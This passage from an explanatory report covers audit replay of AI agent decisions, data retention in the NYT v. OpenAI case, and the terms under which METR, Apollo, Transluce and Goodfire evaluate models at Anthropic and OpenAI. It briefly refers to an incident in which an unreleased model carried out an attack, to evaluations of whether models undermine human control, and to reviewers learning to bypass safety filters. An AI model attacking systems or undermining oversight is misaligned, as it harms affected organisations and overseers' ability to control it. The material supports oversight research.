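The parties' eventual sample was random. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that it covered consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business and API customers. These conversations all took place before the preservation order, which could not restore anything OpenAI had already erased.

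Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the 20 million conversations in November 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* describes three protections she relied on: OpenAI would first remove identifying details, a court order would restrict use of the data, and only the parties' lawyers would see it. She refused to reconsider in December, finding that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk with those protections in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case* (Berg, 2026) reports that a federal judge again ruled for the news organisations on 5 January 2026.

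A sample of this size is well suited to estimating how often something happens. If ChatGPT copied a news article in one conversation per million, the sample should contain about 20 copies. But it is almost useless for investigating one person's complaint, because it is very unlikely to include the conversation in question. OpenAI retained "tens of billions" of consumer logs, so any particular conversation had at most about a 0.2% chance of being selected.

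In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Tests run after that change would have covered the model and the filter together, and could easily have underestimated how much ChatGPT copied before. Without the old logs, the news organisations would have needed the old model running without the filter to measure the earlier copying.

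Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that by July 2026 the plaintiffs had asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs. They also accused it of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content. On 2 November, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the court had not yet ruled on the main copyright question.

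### Keeping less and still being able to replay

A company can reduce the privacy risk of its records without deleting everything, but the method it chooses determines which kinds of replay remain possible.

*Redaction* removes or replaces personal details. If the shop changes the customer's name to "Customer A" in the stored conversation, the auditor can still read what happened and step through the recorded responses. But redaction changes the tokens, so the auditor can't conclude anything from a different answer on re-execution. A strict recorded replay would also stop if it compared the redacted request with a fingerprint of the original, because the two wouldn't match. Statistical re-runs are still useful if the auditor fills the gaps with several realistic substitutes and checks whether the refusal rate changes. Order numbers need the same substitute in the conversation and the database,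 or the lookup will fail.

Automatic redaction can also remove evidence. A tool that deleted every name from ChatGPT's logs might alter copied news articles, which usually contain many names. In the kettle case, removing dates to protect the customer would remove the facts that decide the dispute.

*Encryption with separately held keys* keeps the full content but limits who can read it. The shop could encrypt each case with a separate key and give the key to an independent custodian, who would release it only for an audit or a court order. With the key, the auditor can do any replay the original record would have allowed. Destroying the key makes that case unreadable, including in backups, which makes erasure much easier. But encrypted personal data is still personal data while someone can decrypt it, so the shop needs a lawful reason to keep it and a date for destroying the key.

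In Bolin's account of OpenAI's coding agent, customers with zero data retention store the model's earlier reasoning themselves in encrypted form, and OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. An auditor with the customer's complete files would still need OpenAI's cooperation to read that reasoning.

*Storing fingerprints in place of content* reveals and preserves the least information. If the shop keeps only a hash of the conversation, nobody can replay the conversation from the shop's records. But if the customer saved an exact copy, the auditor can check it against the hash and use it for the replay.

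A plain hash of something short offers little privacy. There are only 100 million eight-digit order numbers, so an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes and find the match. Adding a long secret random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the shop protects that value and keeps it for the auditor.

For most companies, combining these methods in one schedule would be more useful than relying on any one of them. The shop could keep encrypted full records until the usual complaint period ends, then destroy the keys and retain only the manifest. If a customer complained, the shop would suspend deletion of that customer's case and of the rules, prompts and model details connected with it. This schedule would still fail customers who complained late, and faults that nobody noticed in time would stay hidden. To find more of those faults, the shop could keep a small random sample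 of cases for longer, with the personal details replaced, and rerun them whenever it suspected that the agent's behaviour had changed.

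## What outside reviewers are allowed to see and run

An auditor may have no right to see records that a company has kept. The kettle shop can show its own files to anyone, subject to privacy law, but much of what a replay needs belongs to other companies.

### Who holds the pieces

Suppose the shop reaches its model through a cloud company and rents its refund tool from a payments firm. Four parties then hold parts of the September episode:

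- The shop, as *deployer*, has the rule bundle, the prompt template, the harness and the stored conversation.
- The *model provider* has the weights, any instructions that its server adds, and sometimes the only key to the model's encrypted reasoning.
- The *cloud host* knows which chips and serving software handled the request, and how many other requests shared the batch.
- The *tool vendor* has the refund tool's code and whatever data the tool consulted, such as a fraud score.

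The shop's files may be enough for a recorded replay. A statistical re-run also needs the provider's old snapshot and a working substitute for the refund tool. To re-execute the run that produced the refusal letter, the auditor needs the provider and the cloud host to cooperate.

These companies must also keep other people's information confidential. The host can't show the auditor what its other customers typed, although Cankaya's experiments suggest that the batch sizes alone would often be enough. A provider is unlikely to give its weights to a shop's auditor. The auditor could instead take the shop's files to the provider and ask it to run the old snapshot, but the provider would then be checking its own product and reading the customer's chat.

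The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 cover only the model provider. They mainly address the risks of the companies' most advanced models and would not help someone investigate a kettle refund.

### Three levels of access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which model developers can sign, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to clarify this in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They consider how deeply an evaluator can examine the model, how much the developer reveals about it, and how long the evaluator has. They define three access levels and match each to a phrase in the Code.

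The levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, and the paper doesn't connect them to kinds of replay. The last column below makes that connection:

| Level | Phrase in the Code | What the evaluator gets | What an auditor could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | "Best practice" | Queries and answers (black-box access), with minimal information | Statistical re-runs, if the old snapshot is still available |
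| **AL2** | "The state of the art" | Some internals, such as token probabilities (grey-box access), with substantial information | Statistical re-runs, and checks of how likely a stored answer was |
| **AL3** | "More innovative" | Activations, gradients and fine-tuning (white-box access), with comprehensive information | Re-execution, if the auditor can also reproduce the numerical configuration |

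Recorded replay is missing from the table because it doesn't use the model. To step through the kettle case, an auditor needs the shop's transcript and only AL1 access. Even AL3 access can't replace the transcript.

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release with access close to AL1. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an ordinary programming interface and received a little extra information from Anthropic. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR did not have enough hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

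AL2 can include token probabilities, which would save the kettle auditor a lot of work. If the model declines a request 73% of the time, the auditor needs about 840 runs to estimate that rate to within three percentage points. With token probabilities, the auditor could read the rate from a single call, provided the model gave its decision in the first token and didn't reason beforehand.

Even AL3 might not allow exact re-execution. Charnock and colleagues note that developers can offer some white-box tools through an interface without giving evaluators the weights. The developer then still controls the chips, the kernels and the batch size. Fine-tuning is one of the riskier permissions for a developer to grant, but it doesn't help reproduce an old answer because it changes the model.

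Outside reviewers may also have little time. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor looking for a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs might spend much of that week getting it to appear. Charnock and colleagues also recommend stable access, meaning that evaluators can keep using a model after the developer has replaced it. For replay, stable access matters more than most of the differences between the levels.

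Real arrangements often combine levels of access. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack received transcripts with full reasoning but could not run the main model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. An agreement is therefore easier to judge if it states separately what the reviewer can run, read and keep using.

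### Reviewing a document

Some reviewers work mainly from a developer's own account. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), all from METR, relied solely on the company's internal report from August. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

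Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments without altering their conclusions.

A review of this kind can test whether a document's evidence supports its argument, but not whether the document describes each episode accurately or leaves out worse ones. If the kettle shop gave its auditor a two-page account of the refusal, the auditor could notice that 34 days after the order might be only 28 days after delivery, but could not check either figure.

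Reviewers given a little more material can find errors of fact. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report using non-public documents as well as the report itself, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but accepted its conclusion, partly because of later tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the material from an earlier review included five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

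By November METR had much wider access to Anthropic's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer with only the public report would have struggled to reach the second conclusion.

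### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and internal tools. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

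| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| **Models, transcripts and code** | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models and training checkpoints, records of selected runs and, where an assessment needs it, source code |
| **Staff interviews** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Varies; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
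| **Redaction** | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| **Right to publish** | No veto; METR may say whether it considers a redaction justified | Assessors write their own reports and may explain how redactions affected them; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

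Anthropic's terms are broader on paper, but METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research shows how much redaction can still matter. For that assessment, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which goes well beyond the categories announced in October. Some of the redacted evidence was hard to describe without revealing it.

OpenAI's terms vary by assessor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of METR's first task, which is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can query versions of the model saved during training and read transcripts and monitoring records from the same run. It sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within agreed limits. With the saved versions and transcripts, METR might be able to replay a suspicious episode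 from the middle, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule could prevent an employee's mistaken remark from being published as fact, but it could also keep a correct remark out of the public report if Apollo can't access the records that would prove it.

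Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of OpenAI models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI approves the staff, pays for computing but not for their work, and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

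The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. Under these terms, Transluce could not have published its results on HPIM, the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes there, but the public has to trust the committee to act on what it learns.

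Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

### What evaluators ask for

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed a standard for investigating serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead such investigations, or at least to review them in depth. The investigators should be able to:

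- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- obtain complete transcripts or environments, so that they can reconstruct the important incidents;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count how often similar incidents happened during training.

For a deeper inquiry, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. That would require retraining the model, which is far more expensive than a replay. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and recommends publishing basic facts sooner.

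Investigators need transcripts to see what happened and environments to test what caused it. An agreement that offered only one of these might satisfy the wording of the second demand and still prevent half the inquiry.

The August investigation of the Hugging Face attack was deliberately too limited to meet this standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted beforehand that METR had openly described the investigation as a brief review of specific questions, not a comprehensive search for root causes.

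METR's approach to transparency, published on 14 October, includes the right to disclose redactions. METR used this right in its November assessment of Anthropic. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring systems, following a separate METR proposal also dated 14 October.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research asks for outside evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's. It argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside a company before its release, and the danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. An auditor of such an incident would need the monitoring records from that time and the training checkpoint involved, since the released snapshot might behave differently.

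Giving a few reviewers access does not let anyone else check their work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and tell good evaluators from poor ones. Cotra helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and acknowledges that the team published its methods but not its prompts or code. Outsiders therefore couldn't repeat the team's AI-assisted reading of the transcripts even if OpenAI released them all. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

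### Why developers limit access

Developers have several reasons for keeping material back, and some are stronger than others.

Security is the most obvious reason to limit what outside reviewers can see and run. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can examine a model's safety filters may learn how to bypass them, and that a leak would help attackers. Evaluators sometimes also use versions of a model that don't refuse harmful requests, which a malicious evaluator could misuse. Transcripts can be dangerous too, since a full record of a successful cyberattack could include working attack code and stolen passwords.

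Outside organisations can also be targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it considered both near misses and increased its spending on security.

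Claims of trade secrecy are harder for outsiders to assess. Anthropic lists computing and training information among the things it considers commercially sensitive. Token probabilities alone can reveal facts about a model's size and design, according to Charnock and colleagues, and an evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. But a company could also claim trade secrecy to hide an embarrassing fact, and readers of a redacted report can't tell whether it has.

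Letting reviewers read real conversations raises privacy concerns. The kettle customer who mentioned a hospital stay did not agree to let an evaluator read about it. Anthropic's own engineers had limited access to users' conversations when they investigated the faults of 2025, so some limits on outsiders are reasonable.

Most of these risks are better reasons to control how reviewers work than to refuse them access. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, reading rooms, confidentiality agreements and logs of what each reviewer opened. OpenAI already provides a secure environment on its premises. These measures take staff time, but they let a reviewer examine a dangerous transcript without taking a copy away. They protect trade secrets less well, because reviewers still remember what they have read.

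### Access that a company can withdraw

Critics of these arrangements object more to who controls the access than to any one restriction. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) responded in September to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it, and METR's staff would know the company could remove them if they caused trouble.

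Gyges also questions METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR takes no cash from the developers for its services but accepts free use of their models, and that use can be worth millions of dollars. Gyges traces part of METR's funding to a donor organisation whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. The money came through another institution's programme, and Gyges concedes there is no proof that anyone intended it for METR.

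METR's small size also limits what it can review. It has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts in its search for incidents. If METR's six embedded staff each read one a minute without stopping, they would need about 150 years to read them all. They have to depend on automated searches, and probably on tools that Anthropic built.

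Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms, and Anthropic's decision to give up the veto answers part of the criticism. METR has also published findings unfavourable to Anthropic, including the two reviews that called the company's evidence inadequate. These findings are good evidence that METR will criticise a company that gives it access, but they don't show how often reviewers soften a judgement to keep that access. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that they made some decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies.

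Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", and critics say the company's programme falls short of that. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. Investigators can learn from staff which records to ask for. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

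Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI created it voluntarily, and considers the assessors credible. But OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of commitments by AI companies, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as an apparent retreat. Outsiders could complain about the narrower terms but could not enforce the original promise, which supports Gyges's main point.

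### What a power of inspection would add

A law could give inspectors access that a company can't withdraw when their questions become inconvenient. It could also cover all four parties in the kettle case, because an inspector with the right powers could order each of them to preserve and produce its part of the record. METR's agreement with Anthropic doesn't bind a cloud host or a payments firm. Penalties for refusing or for destroying evidence would give the companies a reason to comply.

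The EU already has a limited power of this kind. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and fine a provider that refuses. The power is for checking compliance with the Act and investigating large-scale risks, so it wouldn't help a customer with a disputed refund.

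Even with a legal order, an agency can't recover what a company never logged or has already deleted. It would also need people who could restore an old environment and recognise when a replay had gone wrong.

Giving reviewers legal powers could also make their findings less public. US bank examiners can demand far more than METR can, but their reports are normally confidential. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets it publish its conclusions and criticise the company's redactions. A law that gave inspectors compulsory access but kept their findings secret would help the regulator but leave other researchers little to check. To avoid this, legislators could require inspectors to publish their methods, their main evidence and a description of whatever they withheld.
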